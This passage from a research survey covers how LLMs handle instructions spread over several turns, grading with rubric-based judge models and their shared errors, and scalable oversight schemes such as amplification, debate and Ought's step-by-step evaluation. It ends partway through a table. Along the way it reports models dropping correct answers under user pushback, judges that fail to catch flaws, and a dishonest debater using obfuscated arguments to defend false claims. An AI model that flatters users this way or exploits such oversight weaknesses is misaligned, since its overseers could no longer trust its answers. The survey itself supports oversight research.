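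Newer models lose less, but the loss remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, although some lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models and found average losses ranging from 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o, which was also in the original test, lost 19.

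### Missing facts and attachment to early answers

A model could do badly in these conversations because it misses facts spread over several messages or because it keeps an early answer when it should revise it. Laban and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on four of the tasks help distinguish between these causes.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 |
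| All the pieces as a list, one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated at the end | 76.6 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |

Breaking up the wording lowered performance by only about two points, but spreading the pieces over several messages lowered it by another 32. Restating the pieces at the end, which also gave the model one more try, recovered 17.5 of those points. That last message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14 must come from something in the conversation other than missing or scattered facts. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, answer too soon and then rely on their own wrong answers.

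To test the influence of the earlier replies, Li and colleagues took completed conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. They left the user's messages unchanged. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, about a seventh of what the models had lost by getting the instruction in pieces. Filler about as long as the original replies worked equally well in a smaller comparison, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

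The average effect is small, but it combines large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But the average effect also differed by type of task. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calls to software tools and lowered them by 13 points on coding, perhaps because the model's earlier code contained work it could reuse.

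A single reply can determine whether a model succeeds at a task. Li and colleagues selected 157 cases in which a model had solved a task when given the whole instruction but failed when given it in pieces. In 48% of them, replacing one early reply could turn the failure into a success. The harmful reply's position in the conversation mattered little, so deleting the first or latest reply isn't a reliable fix. The researchers identified the harmful replies by trying each replacement and checking the result against the known answer, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't do.

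Some of the strongest current models also tend to repeat an earlier answer when asked the same question again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 240 short moral stories. Suppose a model calls an action wrong in 80% of new conversations. If a planted earlier verdict of "acceptable" had no influence, the model should switch to "wrong" 80% of the time when asked again. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of switching away from planted minority verdicts was only about half what this reasoning predicts, and less than 40% of the predicted rate when the verdict came with a rationale. Almost all of these models ran without visible reasoning. Unlike Armstrong's experiment, this one doesn't measure how an earlier answer affects the answer to a different question.

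Making a model more likely to change its answers helps only if it has some way to find better ones. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, a user objected to the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the problem when the objection was civil, and most of the new calculations reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

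*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to wait while facts are missing, then answer as they would have if they had received the whole instruction at once. In five models, this largely closed the performance gap between piecemeal and complete instructions, even though the only answers used in training were the models' own. Much of the original loss therefore seems to come from a habit of answering too soon rather than an inability to use facts that arrive in pieces.

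### Shared and fresh contexts

Someone who splits a judgment into sub-questions for a language model can ask them all in one conversation or ask each in a new one. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two approaches in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can write out plausible steps but base its conclusion on something else, such as a hint in the prompt.

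The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single context. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, then received all the answers and gave a final one. To test faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. If the final answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the reasoning. They also added hints that pointed to a wrong answer.

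Answering each question in a separate context produced the most faithful reasoning. This method was less accurate than step-by-step reasoning but more accurate than answering immediately. The result predates models trained to reason at length, and the newer experiments test only parts of the comparison.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) suggests that even irrelevant context can affect how a model reasons. It gave models difficult problems under four conditions: alone, beside a second unrelated problem, after a long extract from Shakespeare, and after other problems in the same conversation. The additional context shortened the models' reasoning. A test of whether one sub-answer influences another should therefore include a version in which the earlier question is unrelated, to separate the answer's influence from the effect of a longer conversation.

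Asking each sub-question in a new context removes both effects. But if a model rather than a fixed rule combines the answers, it has to read them in some order, which could reintroduce an order effect. Using new contexts also doesn't prevent errors that the model makes in every context, or the influence of a hint in a sub-question's wording.

Isolation can also cause problems when one answer depends on another. A model can't judge whether a budget is large enough without knowing what the plan involves. If each context contains only part of a grant proposal, the model may approve a plan in one context and find its budget too small in another, and neither contains enough information to reveal the conflict.

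A compromise is to pass on only the earlier answers that a later question needs. Huang and Zhang found that models held on more firmly to a verdict that came with a rationale, which suggests leaving the rationale out. But a model that receives only the answer is less likely to notice that the reasoning behind it was wrong.

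## Grading by checklist and by overall verdict

Developers need to grade far more model answers than people could read, so they give much of the work to judge models. A judge model can read an answer and return one overall verdict, but developers increasingly give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and ask it about each one separately. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score a few broad qualities such as fluency, from atomic rubrics, which contain only yes/no checks. An atomic rubric is a checklist, and it needs a combination rule to turn the separate results into one grade.

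### From criteria to a grade

Someone first has to write the criteria. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides them for 101 requests to AI systems that search the web and write reports. One expert drafted each request and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final changes. Each request has 20 to 43 criteria. Some cover what the user asked for, and others cover what a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults such as false statements. The project took over 2,800 hours of human work. Because writing criteria by hand takes so much work, many developers have a model write them instead.

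The judge model then reads the request, the answer and the criteria, and gives a verdict on each criterion. A program combines the verdicts. According to *Prosa* (2026), an overall score hides the reasons for the result and is harder to reproduce because the judge has to weigh many qualities at once. *Autorubric* (2026) adds that judging each criterion separately reduces halo effects and lets developers see which criteria the judge applies unreliably.

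Checklists are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A program can set the reward by checking a sum or a piece of code, but it can't check medical advice, so developers use the score from a checklist as the reward.

A model's verdict on a single check often matches a person's. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 checks. But a model can still get a simple check wrong. One criterion in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a reply made up only of such questions. The model correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as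 met.

### The arithmetic of combination rules

Suppose a good answer has a 95% chance of passing each check, and mistakes on different checks are independent. Its chance of passing all *n* checks is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 74% for 6 checks and 54% for 12. To have a 95% chance of passing all 12, it would need a 99.6% chance of passing each one.

Developers accept this drawback because a strict rule catches flaws. Suppose another answer has one serious flaw that only one of the 12 checks tests for, and that check detects it 90% of the time. The flawed answer does as well as the good one on the other 11 checks.

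| Rule for 12 checks | Good answer passes | Flawed answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| All must be yes | 54% | 6% |
| At most one no | 88% | 60% |
| Majority must be yes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A majority rule over 12 checks is useless when a single fault should be enough to fail an answer, because the answer can still pass the other 11. The rule works better when all the checks measure roughly the same thing, because a bad answer then fails most of them.

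Averaging has a similar weakness. The good answer passes 95% of its checks on average and the flawed one 88%, a gap of 7 percentage points. But chance typically moves a good answer's score by about 6 points, so averaging often ranks the two wrongly. Averaging suits answers that differ in many small ways. A developer can keep it from hiding a serious flaw by making a few checks compulsory and averaging the rest, but has to know in advance which checks to make compulsory.

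These figures depend on the checks being independent, as in the conjunction problem that juries face. The share of good answers that pass all 12 checks would be 95% if the same 5% failed every check, and 40% if no good answer failed more than one.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer can also put each check to several judge models and take the majority verdict. If three judges each wrongly fail a good answer on 5% of checks, independently of one another, the majority wrongly fails it on 0.7%. A good answer's chance of passing all 12 checks then rises from 54% to 92%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 54%.

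Real judges share many of their mistakes. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent judges,

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51, even when they were unanimous. Using judges from different model families, or with different styles of prompt, did not remove the shared errors.

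Judges with a different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared ordinary judge models with Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

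### What happens as checks are added

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested checklists on reports with known flaws. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with a list of its settings and security weaknesses. For each system they prepared two correct reports and four that each contained one flaw, such as a missed weakness or an invented one. A judge model answered the checks by comparing each report with its system's list, and a report had to pass every check.

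When a person wrote the checks, going from two to four to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 74% to 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. With checks written by a model, only 20.8% of correct reports passed the first four, and 4.2% passed all 12. Most of the checks that failed correct reports required something the task did not, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

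In this task, it hardly mattered whether the judge received the checks as a list or as a single paragraph to apply as a whole. Correct reports passed the six human-written checks 95.8% of the time with the list and 97.9% with the paragraph. They passed the 12 model-written checks 4.2% of the time in both formats. Changing the judge model moved the results by only a few points, but all the judges were Claude models. There were only 24 correct reports, so each one accounts for 4.2 percentage points.

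Across 12 versions of the checklists, the product of the pass rates for the separate checks was within 2 percentage points of the share of correct reports that passed the whole checklist. This suggests that assuming independent errors was good enough here. Some of the predictions were easy, though, because when one check fails almost every correct report, the product and the actual share are both close to zero whether or not the errors are independent.

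Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment with human labels from two datasets, SummEdits and RAGTruth. For SummEdits, people labelled summaries of conversations as consistent or inconsistent with the original. For RAGTruth, people checked answers and summaries for claims the source doesn't support.

| | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: flawed caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught |
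|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, adding checks mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. On RAGTruth, three checks did about as well overall as a single verdict, but ten did much worse. One of the ten checks forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supported, and it rejected more than half of the faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually takes light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

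On RAGTruth, 75.0% of the faithful responses passed when the judge read the ten checks as a paragraph, compared with 41.2% when it answered them as a list. The criteria were identical, so the difference is an effect of splitting them into separate questions. Unlike the program that combines the separate answers, a judge that applies the paragraph as a whole can excuse one borderline inference.

The rule can be relaxed without changing any check. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one "no" on a model-written checklist, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording the checklist had left that share at 5.6%. But allowing one "no" also passes every flawed report that fails only one check. On another of their checklists, 24 of the 72 flawed reports failed only one check.

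When the judges only had to give an overall verdict on whether a security report was correct, they passed every correct report, but they also passed at least 75% of the reports that had missed a weakness. They had not been instructed to look for omissions.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

A checklist can also miss omissions if it is built from the wrong text. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judge models compare a candidate answer with a reference answer and say whether the reference supported it fully, partly or not at all. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared four designs:

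- *Holistic*: the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported details together, without listing claims.
- *Split the candidate*: the judge lists the claims in the candidate and looks for each in the reference.
- *Split the reference*: the judge lists the claims in the reference and looks for each in the candidate.
- *Split both*: the judge makes both lists.

The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, one of the judges, gave the right label.

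| | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| Split the candidate | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Split the reference | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Split both | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate was less accurate than the holistic design for all four judges tested, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. Splitting the reference was more accurate than both for each of the three judges tested with it, and used 28–29% more tokens than the holistic design. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate did at least as well as the holistic design for every judge, though the difference was significant for only two.

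The likely reason is that the deficient answers had different faults in the two datasets. In ASQA, they left something out. Suppose the reference gives the dates on which the Thirteenth Amendment was passed and ratified, and the candidate gives only the second. A judge that lists the candidate's claims finds one claim and confirms it, missing the omission it would have found by listing the reference's claims. In TruthfulQA, the deficient answers contradicted the reference, so the false statement appears in the list of the candidate's claims, where the judge has to examine it.

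Zhang offers this as a hypothesis, since the designs differed in other ways. Unlike the holistic instructions, the instructions for splitting the candidate originally didn't mention completeness, but adding it didn't close the gap in a small follow-up test.

The size of the ASQA result depends on how Zhang constructed the labels. The fully supported answers were exact copies of the reference, and the partly supported ones contained only the first half of the answers listed in the dataset. A judge that checks an answer for items missing from the reference list is therefore testing almost exactly what the labels measure.

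Zhang then labelled 60 of the cases by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported, because what they did say was correct. Measured against those labels, every judge was most accurate when the candidate was split and least accurate when the reference was split. The differences were small. GPT-4.1 got 54 cases right when the candidate was split, 53 with the other method, and 51 when the reference was split. A developer therefore has to decide whether an incomplete answer is a fault before choosing what to split.

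### Listing the evidence before the verdict

A judge can also make a correct list and then ignore it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judge models factual claims with evidence that people had already collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three judges read both parts and answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

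In the main test, four newer judges considered 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting. They wrongly chose one side in 21% to 48% of cases. Xu then divided the task into two stages. A judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without giving a verdict. It then gave its verdict in a new context that contained its list and the original evidence.

| | Wrongly chose a side, before | Corrected | New errors of this kind | Wrongly chose a side, after |
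|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 24 | 7 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 20 | 8 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 30 | 16 | 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 14 | 19 | 37 |

Listing the evidence first corrected at most about half the errors, and Mistral Small 4 made more errors than before. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly reported conflict in 11 more of the 100 claims with one-sided evidence, so its total errors fell by only six. gpt-oss-120b improved most clearly, with 14 fewer errors on claims with conflicting evidence and no more on the one-sided ones.

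The lists were often good. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side, it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done the same in 23 of its 33 errors. The models lost this information in the last step, much as doctors did when they rated the features of a biopsy well but its overall severity badly.

Replacing that last step with a fixed rule didn't solve the problem. Xu had a model divide each claim into parts and label the evidence for each part. A program then worked out the verdict. On claims with one-sided evidence, accuracy fell to 39%, compared with 78% for the panel's ordinary verdicts. The program gave a conflict over a minor part as much weight as one over the main point.

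The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than the lists. Xu's standard instructions defined "conflicting" in detail, told the judge not to choose a side in such cases, and gave three examples. When given only a short description of each label, the four judges wrongly chose a side in 59% to 64% of cases.

A majority vote can also overrule a judge that correctly declines to choose a side. Xu examined 27 claims on which the panel of three had wrongly chosen a side. All three judges made the mistake on 14 of them, and on the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to choose.

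All these counts rely on the dataset's labels, and even people find conflicting evidence hard to identify. When two reviewers examined 20 of the claims, one thought three had truly conflicting evidence and the other thought two did, but they picked none of the same claims.

### One criterion at a time or all together

Sending the judge each criterion in a separate request keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it costs more than sending the whole list at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of HealthBench criteria, but every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. This is about what one would expect, since ten independent verdicts, each with an 88.7% chance of matching, would all match 30% of the time. When the researchers repeated a test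 unchanged, at least 98% of the verdicts stayed the same, so random variation explains little of the difference. Reordering the list could also reverse a verdict, which is path dependence if it changes the final grade.

Asgari and colleagues found almost no such interference with newer Claude models. When they moved a check to a longer or shorter list, 2.1% to 3.5% of its answers changed, compared with 0% to 3.2% when they repeated the same test. They also used different tasks, so the newer models may not be the reason.

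The researchers who worked with Qwen3 also trained models to give the same verdicts when grading a full list of criteria as when grading each criterion separately. For Qwen3-8B on a set of scientific questions, the share of answers with no changed verdicts rose from 22% to 59%. The training treats the separate verdicts as the standard, though they are more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

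Comparisons with human ratings show a small, uneven benefit from separate requests. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays on five qualities. They measured how similarly the models and people ranked the essays, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On one essay topic, separate requests increased agreement on four of the five qualities for each model, by at most 0.05.

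Scoring qualities separately did not reliably beat an overall score either. On the same topic, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 for overall scores and between 0.36 and 0.50 for the separate qualities. Llama's was 0.58 for overall scores and at most 0.56 for any quality. Agreement also tended to fall when Huynh and colleagues combined the scores with a strict rule, under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one.

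In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, switching between separate criteria and whole rubrics left all the main conclusions unchanged, including the finding that judges make the same mistakes.

The halo effect is a common argument for separate requests, but judge models may be no more prone to it than people are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judge models with two human raters on the same qualities of the same essays, and no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people. The result depended heavily on the statistical method, and the researchers consider the question unresolved.

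### Clearer criteria and agreement with people

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous, and a clearer version might make the grading more accurate. Han and Kim tested this with five judge models from three companies. They divided each rubric into smaller criteria and had a model rewrite the ones the judges disagreed on most. They then compared the judges' scores with human ratings, which the rewriting model had not seen.

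On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so it mattered that Han and Kim had chosen the disputed ones. Their rewriting did not detectably change the judges' agreement with expert ratings. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

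If a criterion can be read in two ways, a model can clarify it by choosing either reading. The judges will then agree, but the human raters may have had the other reading in mind. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, and a small number of human ratings to decide what those criteria should mean.

In grading the security reports, a few human decisions made a large difference. Asgari and colleagues started with a model-written checklist that passed 5.6% of correct reports. They then showed a model 36 reports labelled as acceptable or not, and after one revision the checklist passed more than 80% of correct reports and caught as many flawed ones as before. Models that reviewed checklists without labels tended to impose their own standards for a good report. A human-written checklist initially passed 97.2% of correct reports, but after four rounds of review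 by Claude Opus 5.5 it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

The reviews also removed useful checks. To measure each check's contribution, the researchers split the credit for each caught flaw equally among the checks that detected it. Of the 186 checks that the models deleted, 78 had caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only two had ever failed a correct report.

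## Supervising AI through sub-questions

A checklist is useful only if the grader can tell whether an answer passes each check. But developers also want AI systems to do work that no single person can evaluate, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Several proposals for scalable oversight rest on the hope that people can still judge small pieces of such work, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Someone has to choose the pieces, and a poor choice can change or even remove the question people need to answer.

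### Building up from questions a person can answer

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, which trains a model on answers that a person works out with the model's own help:

1. The person reads a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the sub-question.
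3. The person reads that answer and asks another sub-question, and so on for a fixed number of turns.
4. The person uses the sub-answers to answer the original question.
5. Training makes the model more likely to give the person's answer by itself.

At first the model answers at random, so it doesn't help the person. Once it has learned to copy the person's answers to the simplest questions, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, so the process doesn't need a person for every question.

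The path matters by design, because the person chooses each sub-question after reading the previous answers. The person then combines all the answers by judgment rather than by a fixed rule. A mistake in the first answer can lead to a different second question. If the final answer is then wrong too, the model learns that answer and may repeat the mistake when it helps with later questions.

This dependence can be harmless when every sub-answer is correct. One test task used a rule that turns each number from 1 to 64 into another, and the task was to find what a given number becomes after applying the rule up to 64 times. For 64 applications, someone could ask what the number becomes after 32, and then what that result becomes after 32 more. The second question depends on the answer to the first, but splitting the applications into 20 and 44 would give the same final number.

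Christiano and colleagues tested five tasks of roughly this kind, with a program instead of a person choosing the sub-questions. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers note that these tests don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

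### Working on a piece without seeing the whole

The non-profit research lab Ought worked on a broader idea, which its *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Whoever writes the program, which Ought calls a recipe, chooses how to split the reasoning, and the program can also combine the results. Each worker, whether a person or a model, sees only one piece. If the recipe is fixed and the pieces are independent, the order in which workers do them can't affect the answer. The order can matter when one piece depends on the result of another.

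Researchers at OpenAI used a fixed split to summarise whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A program cut each book into passages, and a model summarised every passage. The program then joined neighbouring summaries for the model to summarise again, until one summary was left. People could judge the summary of a passage without reading the rest of the book. The researchers describe the method as a form of iterated amplification, except that the split is fixed and training starts with the smallest pieces.

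Using a fixed split doesn't remove the influence of earlier answers. The model read its summaries of earlier passages as background for later ones, so an early misunderstanding could spread to later summaries. A summary can also drop a detail that becomes important only at the end. If the summary of a detective novel's second chapter leaves out a stain on a coat, the model can't recover that detail when the stain turns out to be the key to the murder in chapter 30. People who had read the books gave about 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people.

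### Following one branch of an argument

In *debate*, two AI systems choose the sub-questions by arguing with each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that the systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

The full case for an answer may be a huge tree of arguments, objections and replies. A debate follows a single branch, because each statement responds to the one before. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali if the debate stopped after two statements, Alaska if it stopped after three, and Bali again if it stopped after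 four. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide earlier.

They also describe debates about numbers, in which one branch can settle a question about the whole tree. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

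| Round | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8: four | 9–16: three | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12: one | 13–16: two | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–14: one | 15–16: one | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15: one | 16: none | 15 |

The judge only has to add two numbers in each round and then check whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Bob wins. For a range up to about a billion, the same method takes 30 rounds. But if Bob had disputed the range from 1 to 8 in the first round, Alice could have defended it honestly and won. When Alice's original claim is false, the verdict is correct only if Bob disputes a range that contains an error in every round.

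Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side might need an impossibly long computation to play perfectly. The paper presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more.

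In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge and gave it only six pixels of each image. The program identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

Results with human judges have been mixed. In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about short stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debate did help on questions from the same collection. In that study, the judges couldn't see the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to end the debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a language model as the judge and found that the judge became more accurate after the debating models had practised against copies of themselves.

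### A false step that nobody can find

Bob can expose Alice's lie about the primes only if he knows which half contains it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported debates between people, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions, in which the honest debater didn't know which part of the argument was wrong. A dishonest debater could defend a wrong answer with a long, complicated argument that the honest debater couldn't rebut simply. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

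*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two huge primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding either factor. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do. If her opponent, Bob, picks a range at random, he has a 99% chance of picking one where Alice is right.

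In the proposed alternative, Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. If Bob puts all 100 claims at 99%, Alice can't reliably fault any of them, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. A proof supports the method, but it assumes that a correct answer has at least one supporting argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities, and nobody knows how many real questions have such an argument.

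### Ought's film reviews

These proposals all assume that people can judge a step correctly without seeing its full context. Ought tested this assumption with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using Roger Ebert's film reviews.

For each review, someone who had read all of it wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. This expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from narrower claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

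Each judge saw only one step and never saw the review. Some judges saw a narrower claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the narrower claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. In debate, by contrast, judges usually read the whole exchange before they decide.

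Ought tested three versions of each argument tree. At depth 0 the judges saw only the main claim, at depth 1 they saw it with quotations, and at depth 2 the argument also included the narrower claims. The main analysis covered 49 trees, 24 of them with true main claims, and 2,722 judgments.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
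| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The accuracy figures for the first two depths include two more trees, which had too few judgments at depth 2. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 at each depth. The arguments therefore helped, but even at depth 2 the procedure rejected more than half of the true claims. The results don't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, and some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read.

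The figures also depend on two settings that Ought chose after seeing the judgments. Since people disagreed about each step, Ought had to decide which of their estimates to use and how high it had to be. At depth 2, the best settings used an estimate close to the lowest one and required it to exceed 23%. Raising that minimum to 29% reduced accuracy to 0.67. Using the 25th-percentile estimate with a minimum of 50% gave 0.59, and using the median with a minimum of 75% gave 0.55, no better than judges who had seen no evidence. Because Ought chose settings that suited these reviews, the procedure would probably do worse on new ones.

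Short quotations caused many of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers, but he or she meant immature people in their twenties. The whole review made this clear, since it mentioned that one of them had graduated from college and included other evidence of their age, but no single remark was enough to refute the claim. Each judge could read only 200 characters of rebuttal, while a review might be 5,000 characters long.

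An argument can also lack evidence it needs, and nobody can quote missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The narrower claims mentioned the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert had no quotation that would show it.

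Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without calling it good, and no single sentence is convincing by itself. Ought hoped that deeper trees would help because they can hold more evidence, but they also contain more steps at which a true claim can fail.

Ought separated the judges to stop one answer from influencing another, but the pool was small, and many people judged several steps from the same tree. Ought asked them to report when they already knew too much and excluded those judgments. Another weakness is that Ought's own staff wrote the claims and built the arguments, and they chose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. The results are more useful for learning how such a scheme can fail than for estimating how accurate it could be.

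### When a model chooses the sub-questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke each question into sub-questions, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the sub-questions on which its confidence was below 80%, and could change its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

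The comparison covered 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least sure of its answer. They came from eight sets:

- FACTS Search asks for facts that people can look up.
- QuALITY asks about long stories.
- Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond need expert knowledge.
- BIG-Bench contains reasoning puzzles.
- Hidden Agenda, SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies contain records of an AI assistant's behaviour, and ask whether it is suspicious.

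The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. The human results are majority votes.

| | Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | With sub-questions | Share of sub-questions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
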